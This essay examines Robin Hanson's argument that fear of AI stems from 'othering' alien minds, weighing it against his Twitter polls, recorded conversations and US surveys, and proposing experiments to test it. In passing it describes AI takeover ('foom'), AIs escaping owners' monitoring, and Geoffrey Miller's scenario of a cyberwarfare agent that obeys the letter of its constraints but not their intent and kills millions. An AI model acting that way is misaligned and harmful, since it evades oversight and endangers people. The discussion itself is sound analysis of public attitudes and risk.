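# Do people fear AI because it is alien? Robin Hanson's claim and the evidence

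## What Hanson claims about fear of AI

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people fear artificial intelligence (AI) largely because they expect it to be very different from themselves, and that they respond to it much as many humans respond to foreigners or to other races. People who worry about AI usually say that machines could take most jobs, escape their owners' control, or wipe out humanity. Hanson thinks these scenarios account for less of the fear than they seem to.

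Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University, according to AI Impacts, a research project that interviewed him in 2019. He also writes the blog Overcoming Bias. He has long doubted that a single AI could suddenly take over the world. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers who expect AI to destroy humanity, debated this question with colleagues in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

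Hanson uses "other" as a verb, meaning to mark a group as different from "us" and to treat it with suspicion or hostility for that reason. His "AI descendants" are future AIs, which he regards as heirs of our civilisation, as children are. An AI is aligned if it has the goals and values its makers would want, and unaligned otherwise. Hanson also calls a generation of humans unaligned when its values depart from those its ancestors would have wanted. "Foom" is the scenario in which one AI suddenly improves itself far beyond all rivals and takes control.

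Hanson developed the claim in a series of posts and essays from 2022 onwards. Over that time he changed both the claim and which people's fear he was explaining.

### Fear of change

In June 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared, Hanson posted *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* on Overcoming Bias, mainly for people who research and write about AI risk. He discussed three concerns. The first was that AI might displace workers. He answered that automation had had no average effect on wages or the number of workers in the more automated jobs over the previous two decades. The second was that AIs might seize resources from their owners. He answered that firms and armies already live with the possibility of coups, and that liability insurance can cover harm to bystanders. The third was that our world may be stable and worth living in only because of a partly accidental arrangement of habits, institutions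 and values, and that AI could push this arrangement out of its safe range or speed up a drift already under way.

In 2022, Hanson attributed only one of the three concerns, the worry about drift, to fear of change. He said it was "much more about change in general than about AI in particular", and his later theory grew from this answer. He noted that people have voiced similar concerns about immigration, letting the young question inherited traditions, genetic engineering and gay marriage. He called fears of big long-term change "deep and reasonable", but complained that people aim them at the wrong target, since anyone who dreads large change ought to want to slow all of it.

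In the same post, Hanson said he was "honestly puzzled" that so many AI-risk experts reject Yudkowsky's foom story, the most dramatic scenario, and still regard AI risk as urgent. Perhaps their fear never depended on that scenario, though Hanson did not draw that conclusion at the time. A more ordinary explanation is that these experts believe in other, slower disasters.

After ChatGPT's release, he began to write about a wider group. In his Overcoming Bias post *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson (2023) described a Twitter feed full of worriers. He compared their mood with earlier bursts of anxiety about automation, which by his count have come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, impressive demonstrations led many people to fear, wrongly, that machines would soon do all human work.

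A month later, in April 2023, Hanson posted *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* on Overcoming Bias, this time writing about "most people". Drawing on four decades among futurists and their audiences, he reports that people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone shows them a distant one in plausible detail, and then they become deeply uncomfortable. He had seen this with his own book *The Age of Em*, about a society of "ems", human brains emulated on computers. He argues that people usually avoid this discomfort by dismissing such futures as science fiction. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made that harder because a future full of capable machines is now easy to believe in, and people respond by asking for regulation.

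The post mainly argues that the future was never going to be aligned, with or without AI. Anthropologists have shown that humans are culturally very plastic. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change. Past trends and what Hanson considers our best theories suggest that those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If all three assumptions hold, our human descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour. Some people now alive may live alongside these descendants, who would be stronger in any conflict.

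The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. A fiftyfold speed-up would pack five centuries of cultural change into a decade, and Hanson asks his readers to consider twice that. If change continued at today's pace, the same reasoning would imply that our descendants will grow strange so slowly that hardly anyone alive today would have to deal with them.

Hanson then compares this ordinary future with foom, which he says worries his Twitter followers most, and finds the two similar. He sees three main differences. In foom, the descendants come from metal and mathematics instead of biology, sex and parenting, though he questions whether this matters so much. Foom also assumes much faster change, which he thinks is implausible. Finally, he concedes that foom is less likely to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans, because a single AI takes over instead of a whole world changing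 together. In the default future, older minds might retire and live off their investments, though Hanson warns that nothing guarantees this. A commenter on the post objected that the death of all humans should stand out as a difference between the two futures. The objection seems right, and a person who fears being killed is not obviously afraid of change.

Another commenter offered themselves as a counterexample, saying that they, many of their friends, and thinkers they follow, such as Yudkowsky, welcome new technology in general but fear superhuman AI. "Fear of change" seems to be the wrong explanation for these people's fear, though it may still explain the wider public's.

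Hanson's followers also gave him an answer that did not fit the post's title. In a note added to the post, he reported that most respondents worry far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans, because they presume such humans would still share far more of our values. He added that they could not explain much about why. If people feared change itself, the same amount of change should frighten them equally whether it came through children or machines. These respondents distinguished between the two kinds of descendant, and Hanson needed something besides fear of the future to explain the difference.

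### Fear of the other

Robin Hanson's essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, which the online magazine Quillette published on 14 April 2023, opens by observing that frightened people often band together by saying that some group seems dangerously different. Hanson calls this othering. He says that most people now claim to disapprove of it, even towards animals, but that othering AIs is becoming respectable. He was writing against a petition for a six-month moratorium on AI research, which had ten thousand signatures, and against Yudkowsky's call in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. He describes the frightened people sometimes as "we" and sometimes as "doomers", his word for those who expect catastrophe.

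Hanson gives two causes for the othering of AIs. Part of it is "probably prejudice", a recoil from the idea of a metal mind. The other part is fear of change, made worse by ignorance of what future AIs will be like. He says othering helps people who expect a conflict, or a chance to dominate, to present a united front and refuse to trade or negotiate with the other side as they do among themselves. He reads the last few centuries as showing that this is usually a poor strategy, because societies have done better by drawing their enemies into trade.

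Most of the essay nevertheless answers particular fears on their merits, starting with those Hanson finds most reasonable. He accepts that a sudden move to an AI-dominated economy is likely enough to be worth considering, and that most humans might then starve without charity or some kind of insurance. He also accepts that AIs could join a violent seizure of property, but replies that law and the fear of reprisal restrain such seizures better than kindness does. So he does not claim that othering explains all fear of AI or that every frightening scenario is a pretext.

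Hanson is harsher about foom. In the passages reproduced in *Linkpost: What Are Reasonable AI Fears? by Robin Hanson, 2023*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he reports that foom was the main fear of most respondents to a poll of his 77,000 Twitter followers, and he puts its probability at "much less than one percent". He argues that the scenario requires too many unlikely assumptions. An AI must find a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method, works across a very wide range of tasks and keeps working over many orders of magnitude. It must turn from a tool into an agent that pursues its own goals, and those goals must change radically as it grows. Its owners must fail to notice, even though they have every reason to test and monitor such a valuable system.

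Hanson expects that emulated brains, or ems, may long remain more cost-effective than AIs at many important tasks. He thinks this would undercut many AI fears, at least for people who, like him, see ems as far more human than other AIs. But cheap, fast, copyable ems could put ordinary workers out of their jobs just as AIs could, so the prospect reassures only people who already count ems among "us". This shows how much the line between "us" and "them" matters to his argument.

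In May 2023 Hanson extended the idea from the public to specialists. His Overcoming Bias post *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* draws on conversations he had recorded with people on several sides of the AI-risk debate, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the investor Jaan Tallinn. His best "one-factor model", an explanation that traces most differences of opinion to a single variable, is that "some of us 'other' the AIs more". The variable is partiality, the favouring of one's own side of an us-them divide, in this case humans over AIs. Hanson thinks hardly any other divide provokes so much partiality. People partial to their own race or gender, or to natives over foreigners, tend to think worse of the others' abilities and motives and to believe that each side has a shared essence. He sees the same habits in people partial to humans, and he lists the beliefs that in his experience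 go with this partiality. He takes the opposite view on nearly all of them.

| Question | Those more partial to humans tend to think | Hanson thinks |
|---|---|---|
| How far will human values change without AI? | Slowly, and within limits set by a human core | Greatly and at a growing pace, with no fixed core to limit them much |
| What drives that change? | Evidence, argument and sensible responses to new conditions | Reason only modestly |
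| What keeps the peace today? | Goodwill among humans | Law and competition |
| What will early AIs be like? | Far from humans in values and styles of thought | Similar to humans in many ways, because firms will build them to fit human roles |
| What will later AIs be like? | They will change further and faster than humans | They will drift along with humans until AIs dominate the economy, then with less human influence |
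| Could AIs unite against humans? | Yes: AIs are less varied, more deceptive and better able to coordinate | Better coordination technology will not greatly favour AIs |
| How much do AI minds matter morally? | Less than human minds; they may have no experiences at all | There is no strong reason to favour human minds |

Most of these are at least partly questions of fact, and a person could reach the middle column by studying how companies train AIs or how revolutions start. Hanson allows for this. He writes that seeing differences can lead to othering and that othering can lead people to see differences. His evidence that partiality matters is that the beliefs tend to occur together, which he thinks would otherwise be puzzling. He also applies the model to himself, saying that being on the autistic spectrum plausibly makes him more tolerant of deviant styles of thought, but that this does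 not obviously make him wrong.

### Three claims in one

Hanson's texts mix three claims that can be true or false independently. One is that fear of AI rises with how different people expect AI to be. He states it most plainly when he writes that talk of future AIs sets off "our general fear-of-difference heuristic", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the sentence in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). The AIs it describes differ greatly from us, but they also become very capable and may do so fast, so the sentence does not isolate difference. People might fear a very capable stranger but be at ease with a weak one, so a proper test of the claim would hold capability and speed fixed while varying the difference.

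Another claim is that people fear AI first and find disaster scenarios to explain the fear afterwards. Hanson comes closest to saying this when he compares foom with the ordinary future and finds little difference between them. A link between difference and fear does not establish this claim. Someone may fear a very different AI precisely because the difference makes it seem more likely to be murderous, in which case the scenario causes the fear. Hanson himself allows for causation in this direction, from seen differences to othering.

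Hanson's last claim is that the fear is suspect, though his reasons changed within a year. In 2022 he considered the fear reasonable but misdirected. In April 2023 he considered it dangerous, because a public that saw the future clearly might vote to stop this change and then the next one, until progress halted. The Quillette essay added that the fear was a form of prejudice, and in May he called it a mistake to embrace the intuitions behind the fear, which he traced to evolved habits of factional loyalty. Only these last two objections criticize the fear as a state of mind. The April objection doesn't show that the fear is unfounded, because a well-founded fear can also lead to costly regulation.

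In Carlsmith's reconstruction of Hanson's charge of othering, people worried about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future worth almost nothing. Hanson denies that AIs are worse than future humans in these respects. The extra fear is arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group only if that denial is correct. The charge therefore depends on a forecast of what AIs and future humans will be like, which a survey of people's feelings cannot settle.

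Hanson returned to the subject on 25 September 2026 in *Don't Other AIs*, amid a run of posts mostly about cultural drift and the sources of moral authority. He begins by asking the chatbot Grok 4.6 to summarise the usual human pattern of othering, so he again starts from human behaviour in general, as he did in Quillette. The title is an instruction that presupposes the fear is suspect, whereas his 2023 titles were diagnoses or questions. According to his blog archive, the post had drawn 70 comments by late October, more than twice as many as any neighbouring post from that autumn.

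## Hanson's polls and conversations, and what can be inferred from them

Hanson's evidence about fear of AI comes mainly from polls of his Twitter followers and his conversations with people he invited to discuss AI risk. Both produced results that a theory of AI fear should explain, and one of these results fits his own theory poorly.

### The main fear of Hanson's followers

Shortly before the Quillette essay appeared in April 2023, Hanson asked his 77,000 Twitter followers about their main AI fear. He reports in one sentence that most respondents chose none of the economic and political fears he had just discussed, and feared foom instead. He doesn't give the question wording, options, percentages or number of votes, so "most" could mean 51% or 90%. Usually only a small fraction of followers vote in a poll. If one in a hundred did, about 770 people voted.

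At face value, this result counts against Hanson's claim. He thinks disaster stories explain less of the fear than they seem to, yet most people he asked about their fears picked a disaster story. Hanson interprets the vote differently. Earlier that month he had stressed how similar foom is to the ordinary future of fast cultural change. In the Quillette essay he adds that fears "expand to fill the vacuum" left by our ignorance of future AIs. On this reading, his followers have a diffuse fear of strange descendants, and foom is its most vivid form.

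Foom combines strange goals with sudden, overwhelming power and the death of everyone, so we can't tell from the vote whether a follower fears the strange goals or just fears being killed.

Hanson looks for a deeper cause because he thinks foom is wildly improbable. It would require three things at once, each of which he argues is rare: a sudden large jump in technology, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for long. If the case for foom is that weak, something other than evidence may be making people fear it.

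His followers need not accept his estimate. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the Quillette essay replied that the first two rarities go together, since an AI able to improve itself would also progress fast. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, argued that the goals need not change, because an AI may have bad goals before it becomes powerful. Removing assumptions can make a scenario much more probable. To use invented numbers, a scenario that needs six independent assumptions, each with a 40% chance of being true, has a chance of about 0.4%. With only four of those assumptions, the chance is about 2.6%, more than six times as high. People who reason this way fear the scenario because they think it might happen, so their fear needs no special psychological explanation.

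It is also unclear how many voters had foom in mind. A LessWrong commenter on the Quillette essay thought the winning answer also covered many "slow takeoff" scenarios, in which AIs become dangerous gradually and no single system leaps ahead. Twitter allows at most four options in a poll, so each option tends to be broad. If the commenter is right, the result shows that most voters feared an AI catastrophe, which Hanson labels "foom".

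Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, described a catastrophe of this kind in his reply to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. In his scenario, two nations are in a crisis, and one orders its AI cyberwarfare agent to reduce the other's ability to do damage. The agent is no smarter than people in general, but it is very good at this job and works a million times faster than its human operators. It follows the wording of its constraints but not their intent. Within hours it disables transport, dams and power plants, killing millions. The other nation then releases its own agent. Miller considered such events much more likely over the next decade or so than a foom takeover.

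Miller compares the agent to a strong henchman in a crime film who takes orders too literally, and he puts much of the blame on leaders who give orders in a hurry. A voter with this fear would have had trouble finding a matching option in a poll that compared foom with job losses and seizures of property. The fear is also hard to describe as othering. Miller criticises Hanson for treating AIs either as controllable tools or as beings with their own interests, when the most dangerous ones may be neither.

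### Unaligned AIs and unaligned humans

In Hanson's other result from April 2023, most respondents worried far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans, which fits his theory better. He again gave no numbers, and did not say whether the respondents had voted in a poll or written replies. He commented that they "really can't explain much about why".

The respondents did give a reason, though. They expected AIs to have values further from ours, which is grounds for expecting worse treatment. They could not explain why they expected this. Most people could not explain why an aeroplane stays up either, but they are still right to board one, because they have learned a sound belief from others without learning the argument for it.

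Other people in the same debate did give arguments. Hanson had written in the Quillette essay that AI makers and their customers roughly choose the values in AI behaviour. One LessWrong commenter called this the crux of the disagreement and sided with Yudkowsky, who holds that current methods cannot do this. Someone replied that ChatGPT behaved much better than the raw model OpenAI had built it from, so its makers had roughly chosen its values. Another commenter cited a worry of Nate Soares, who also writes about AI risk, that training that works in familiar conditions will fail once a system becomes capable far beyond them. These engineering arguments bear directly on why an AI might share less with us than a grandchild would.

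Even when people give fluent reasons for a fear, those reasons may not be what caused it. Miller might have feared AI first and worked out his cyberwar scenario afterwards. To find out whether a fear depends on a reason, a researcher has to change the reason and see whether the fear changes too. Hanson could have tried this by asking in follow-up questions whether respondents would still worry about an AI that shared their values, or whether they would worry just as much about human descendants with values as foreign as an AI's.

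Instead, he challenged the respondents' reason. If AIs are so much less aligned than humans, he wrote in a further note, then human descendants must be far less likely to kill earlier generations, even if cultures start to change much faster. He asked readers how sure they were of that. In late May Hanson returned to the comparison in a post, asking readers to imagine a future in which people forever prevent any AI that might take control. The challenge is fair, and few people have probably thought about how their great-grandchildren might treat them. But it tests whether the respondents are right about humans. Someone can trust future humans too much without being partial to them, simply because they have never considered the question.

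### Who votes, and on what question

Hanson's Twitter polls are opt-in, so anyone who sees the question can vote. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on the Quillette essay wondered how the people who would see and answer such a poll compare with other populations. They probably differ a lot, because Hanson has argued about foom in public for many years and his followers are more likely than most people to know the scenario and have a view on it. When Travis M. of the website Clearer Thinking had participants rate 16 concerns about AI, they rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control highest. Hanson's poll is therefore poor evidence about what "most people" fear, which matters because he uses that phrase in his post on fear of the future. It is better evidence about people who follow AI arguments online, who are also the people he was mostly arguing with.

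The wording of a question can distort the answers as much as the choice of voters. Hanson has raised this objection to other people's surveys. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he advised against believing AI researchers who say that human-level AI is fifty years away, partly because they give different dates if the question is worded differently, for instance if asked when most people will lose their jobs. He added that people are consistently overconfident about things that are abstract and far away. His own question about people's main AI fear is also abstract, and concerns events that may be far off. By his own standard, he should have asked it in several ways, with sudden takeover, slow takeover and human extinction as separate options, before relying on the answer.

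### The recorded conversations

Hanson's conversations began with a puzzling disagreement between AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in prediction. In his Overcoming Bias synthesis of May 2023, he quotes a press report on a study by the economist Ezra Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They had asked both groups how likely AI was to leave fewer than 5,000 humans alive by 2100. The median expert said 3.9% and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Hanson had also heard a rumour that the study covered nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and carbon dioxide, and that AI was the only topic on which so large a gap remained after long discussion. In his own experience, too, the sides talked past each other.

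He therefore invited people to talk to him, and recorded and posted most of the conversations. His list has 14 entries and names 16 people, including the AI-risk researcher Katja Grace, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the philosopher Agnes Callard. He drew his one-factor model from these conversations. In it, partiality towards humans explains more of the disagreement than anything else.

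Hanson's argument for the model is that worried people's opinions about AIs and about humans are linked, which he would find "puzzling and hard to explain" without partiality. The opinions about humans, such as the belief that goodwill keeps the peace, are the most interesting part of the argument because a person could hold any of them without having heard of AI.

Yet most of these views are also logically connected. People who think goodwill keeps the peace will be alarmed by powerful AIs that may have none, while people who credit law and competition will expect these to restrain AIs too. If human values will drift without limit anyway, AI adds little to the danger, but if they have a stable core, AI could depart from it. These views are premises of an argument for worrying about AI, so people who accept the argument will tend to hold several of them. They may also have learned them all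 from the same writers.

A commenter on the synthesis proposed that the single factor is instead whether people expect AIs to have values at all. Hanson assumes that AIs will have values, as people do, and asks why ours should count for more. The commenter suggested that many of the people Hanson spoke to doubt this and picture something closer to "grey goo", an imagined swarm of tiny machines that mindlessly copies itself until it has consumed everything. In the commenter's view, they and Hanson disagree about whether AI belongs with things that think, "and then many further ideas cascade from there". This would explain why worried people give AI minds little moral weight and expect no kindness from them, but it explains less well why they think human values change slowly.

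The long disagreement Hanson was responding to may also stem from a lack of evidence. One reader of the synthesis pointed out that historical or scientific findings bring people's estimates closer together on nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and climate change, but that hardly any exist for AI catastrophe. The gap between the two groups of forecasters does not obviously fit partiality either. AI experts put the risk ten times as high as superforecasters did, even though they know the machines best and might be expected to find AI less alien. The press report suggests that some of these experts chose the field because they already thought it important.

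The correlations are Hanson's impressions. He reports no ratings of what each person believed, and he had already published the othering theory when he wrote the synthesis, so he may have mainly noticed the answers that fitted it. Sixteen people would be a small sample even with careful ratings. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and in a group of this size chance alone would produce one of at least 0.5, in either direction, about one time in twenty. Hanson contrasts himself with people more partial to humans on seven questions, which form 21 pairs, so about one pair should reach that level by chance even if all seven opinions were unrelated.

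A larger study could test the one-factor model properly. If partiality were the only link between two opinions, and each had a correlation of 0.7 with it, the opinions would have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, with each other, and no correlation among people who were equally partial. Another factor, such as the belief that AIs have no values, could produce the same pattern, so a researcher would have to measure both. The researcher would also have to measure partiality without mentioning danger, for example by asking how much property people would let an AI own if they knew it was harmless and able to feel.

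### One table, three causes

Even a large survey with good questions may not show what causes a correlation. For example, if a researcher asked 200 people whether AI seems alien to them and whether they fear it, a correlation between their answers might not show that seeing AI as alien causes the fear.

| | Fears AI | Does not fear AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as alien | 82 | 18 | 100 |
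| Does not see AI as alien | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The link between finding AI alien and fearing it is very strong, and a reader of Hanson might take it as proof that othering causes fear. Othering could have produced the table if a hundred people found AI alien and 82 of them became afraid as a result, while only 18 of the other hundred became afraid.

Expected harm could produce the same table. In this scenario, 100 people read about dangerous AI behaviour, conclude that AI will probably hurt them, and become afraid. Of these, 82 then come to see AI as alien, much as people in wartime come to find the enemy strange. Another 100 people expect no harm, but 18 of them find AI alien anyway. This is close to Carlsmith's reconstruction, in which worried people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill and steal.

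A third belief could also be responsible for both answers. Suppose half the sample, 100 people, believe that AIs have no values. In this group, 90 find AI alien and 90 fear it, but neither reaction influences the other. On average, 81 of them (90% of 90) will have both reactions, 9 will only find AI alien, 9 will only fear it and 1 will have neither reaction. Among the 100 who think AIs do have values, the pattern is reversed: 1 has both reactions, 9 only find AI alien, 9 only fear it and 81 have neither. In the whole sample, 82 people then have both reactions, 18 only find AI alien, 18 only fear it and 82 have neither.

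An experiment could distinguish between the three histories, whereas polling more people would not help because all three predict the same four numbers. Researchers would describe a future AI to each participant and decide at random whether it thinks like a human or in an alien way. They would keep its abilities, the speed of its arrival and the stated risk that it will harm people the same. If the alien version still frightens participants more, difference causes fear apart from any harm they expect. In a separate trial, the researchers would vary only the stated risk. If a higher risk makes the same AI seem more alien, expected harm is shaping how people see it. If neither change has these effects, a third belief becomes the more likely explanation. The researchers could test candidates, such as the belief that AIs lack values, by giving participants evidence for or against them.

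The experiment also needs a version that does not mention the risk. Participants may take an alien mind as a sign of danger. If so, the alien AI would frighten them more than the human-like one when they had to guess the risk, but not when they knew it. Participants may also disbelieve the risk they are given, so the researchers should ask them afterwards how much harm they expected.

The experiment could also include Hanson's comparison with human descendants by describing to some participants future humans with the same strange values, power and stated risk as the AI. If these humans frighten people as much as the AI does, Hanson's older explanation, fear of change, would be enough to explain the fear. If the AI frightens people more, they fear it partly because it is an AI, as his theory of othering predicts.

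## What surveys and experiments show about why people fear AI

If Hanson is right that people fear AI mainly because they expect it to be different from them, they should mention its strangeness when pollsters ask an open question about what worries them. Their fear should also fall when AI comes to seem more human or more familiar. Most importantly, among people who expect the same amount of harm from AI, those who find it stranger should fear it more. If people didn't mention strangeness to pollsters, that would count least against his claim, because people often misjudge the causes of their own feelings.

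### How the fear has grown

Far more Americans seem to fear AI now than when Hanson published his 2023 essays. In April 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults and adjusted the results to match the population. It estimated that 72% worried about AI little or not at all in daily life, and that 9% thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026. About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of that month, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The polls' questions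 differ too much to show exactly how much fear has risen.

Pew Research Center has asked the same question since 2021, which allows a cleaner comparison. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021 and 38% in 2022. The share jumped to 52% in 2023 and was 50% in June 2025. The jump came as ChatGPT and its rivals spread, making AI familiar to millions through programs that talk much more like people than earlier software did. If people simply feared AI because it was strange, we would expect concern to have fallen. Hanson could reply that chatbots made a strange future believable, but they also made a dangerous future believable, so the increase could reflect either fear.

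In September 2026 some of the alarm came from within the AI industry. Landymore reports that a researcher left Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading US companies to cooperate in slowing down. Only 26% of the people Politico polled thought such warnings from AI leaders were a marketing stunt. Anyone who believed the warnings had a reason to fear AI that did not depend on how alien it seemed.

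People's fear of AI may not be very strong. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. 27% thought AI likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. If people viscerally recoiled from alien minds, or sincerely believed AI would kill everyone, one would expect AI to rank higher. The result therefore fits poorly with both explanations, unless many people give such answers without much conviction.

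Hanson likens partiality towards humans to partiality towards natives over foreigners. Republicans generally favour stricter limits on immigration than Democrats do, but in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, against 29% of Republicans. This is weak evidence that fear of AI is not simply fear of foreigners applied to a new target. It hardly refutes Hanson, because party also affects how people feel about large companies and regulation.

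### What people say they fear

Pew's open question comes closest to testing whether people mention AI's strangeness unprompted. In the June 2025 survey, 57% of US adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked these people to give their main reason in their own words, then sorted the answers into categories that could overlap. The largest category, with 27%, was the erosion of human abilities and connections. Inaccurate information was mentioned by 18%, people's ability to control AI by 17%, and crime and other misuse by 11%. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam for the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that 9% mentioned job loss. None of these five categories is about AI being alien.

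The respondent Pew quotes to illustrate worry about control thought society would regulate AI too slowly, which is a complaint about governments rather than a fear of foom. The largest category fits Hanson's older explanation, fear of change, better than his later one. One teacher was worried that our human descendants, rather than AI ones, would be strange to us. She wrote that AI was taking over human traits such as curiosity and creativity, and that adults who remember a world without it must pass these traits on to children.

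Yam was nevertheless struck by how many respondents mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, though she gave no figure. Machines kill people in both films, so these answers mix strangeness with danger, as foom does. Pew's question also steered people towards harms. Someone who merely found AI creepy would have had to express that feeling as a risk to society, and a coder might then have put the answer in the control category.

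Respondents are even less likely to mention strangeness when researchers supply the answers. Travis M. recruited 403 Americans through an online platform in October 2025 and had them rate each of 16 concerns from 0, "not at all concerned", to 4, "extremely concerned". Superintelligence, the concern closest to Hanson's subject, ranked 13th, though many neighbouring ranks are too close to separate reliably. Every concern except AI suffering averaged above 2, so a low rank does not mean people were unworried.

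Chapman University's annual survey of American fears uses a longer list, which covers everything from illness to war. According to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026), the researchers collected the latest answers in the spring, and AI entered the top ten for the first time. The Chapman sociologist Ashley Wendell Kranjac cautions that the top ten gives an incomplete picture (Tangermann, *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, 2026). A fear can also move up the ranking because other fears have eased.

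| Kind of fear | Reason given for high risk (Pew, June 2025) | Place among 16 concerns (Clearer Thinking, October 2025) | Place among all fears (Chapman, spring 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, misuse and damage to politics | Inaccurate information 18%; misuse 11% | Misinformation 1st; scams 2nd; authoritarian control 3rd | Harm to the political process 3rd |
| Jobs and the economy | 9% | Job losses 4th | Harm to the economy 7th; replacement of workers in the top 25 |
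| Loss of control | 17% | Ceding control to AIs 7th; superintelligence 13th | None reported |
| Damage to human abilities and relationships | 27% | Relationships with AIs 15th | Harm to personal relationships in the top 25 |
| AI's difference from humans | Not among the five categories | Not on the list | None reported |

The bottom row is empty partly because participants could not tick "its mind is alien" on a list that lacked this option. The other rows are more informative, because most of the leading fears concern what people will do with AI or what will happen to institutions and skills. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. If partiality towards humans dominated people's fears, we would expect the opposite order. But the minority is large, and people who chose one danger may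 also fear the other. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Travis M.'s data also bear on Hanson's one-factor model. People who worried more about one of the 16 concerns tended to worry more about all the others, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Hanson would have predicted a dominant factor, but this one doesn't look like partiality toward humans, because concern about AI suffering rose with every other concern. In his account, people partial to humans give AI minds less moral weight, so those most afraid of superintelligence should care least about AI suffering. The single factor may instead be a general tendency to worry or a habit of choosing high numbers.

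### Futures without a disaster

Some of the best survey evidence for Hanson's claim comes from questions about futures in which nothing goes wrong. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) presents a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, selected to represent the country's adults. The pollsters described futures that AI companies regard as success. A world without work repelled 65% of respondents and attracted 20%. Most (59%) found living in a world run by superintelligent AI unacceptable, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI. If there were a button that would stop AI from advancing, 58% said they would push it.

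Fear of catastrophe alone would not explain most of this opposition, because the scenario had no catastrophe. But a future can be bad for people without killing them. Teslo thinks most people sense that they would lose the leverage they now have through their work and their place in institutions. They would have the same reason to reject a world run by a foreign government or a committee of human experts, so a pollster would have to ask about such a world to learn how much of the 59% is about AI. Some respondents may also have doubted that things would turn out as well as described. The answer on legal rights is the closest to evidence of partiality, but a person who thinks AIs feel nothing can oppose rights for them without favouritism.

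Pew also found a pattern that danger does less to explain. Two thirds of Americans said AI should have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73% said the same about advising people on their faith in God. But about two thirds would give it at least a small role in developing new medicines, where mistakes can kill. People seem to be keeping AI out of matters they regard as human, regardless of how much harm it might do there, though they may also think it would be bad at matchmaking.

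The speed of AI development also bothers people, which recalls the fear of change that Hanson describes. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). But someone who likes change and wants time to test a dangerous machine would give the same answer.

### Stories and wording

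Hanson also suspects that people become afraid first and find disaster stories afterwards. In a small experiment relevant to this, Travis M. gave a random half of the participants one-sentence definitions of the 16 concerns. The other half also read longer descriptions with examples, including one in which an uncontrolled superintelligence could end all life on Earth. Average concern was only 0.14 points higher in the second group on the scale from 0 to 4, and the difference was not statistically significant.

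Hanson would expect this result if stories only add detail to a fear that already exists. But we would also expect it if participants already knew the stories, and 74% of them claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. The short definitions also mentioned harm, so every participant was given a story of some kind. With about 200 people in each group, a study has only a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so the result rules out a large effect of vivid detail but not a modest one.

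A short description of what AI is may affect people's survey answers more than a page about what it could do. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities left out that description, and 48% expected more good than harm. Its researchers suggest that Monmouth's wording made people picture a hostile agent, but Rethink Priorities also offered more answer options, which may explain part of the gap. In the Rethink Priorities data, worry correlated more strongly with expecting net harm from AI than with expecting it to become smarter than people.

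### Human-like machines

If difference causes fear, a human-like machine should seem less threatening than a plainly mechanical one. Experiments on robots test this prediction. Psychologists distinguish between realistic threats, which people perceive to their safety, jobs or resources, and symbolic threats, which they perceive to their identity, values or human uniqueness.

Robots, however, often seem more threatening when they look more human. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) discuss a study in which 900 Japanese respondents watched videos of humanoids and androids in everyday situations and then commented freely. Many feared that people would use the robots for evil, or that the robots' presence would threaten human relations and human identity. Experimenters have also shown that when people see robots as too similar to humans, their belief in human uniqueness weakens, which makes robots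 seem more threatening and damaging.

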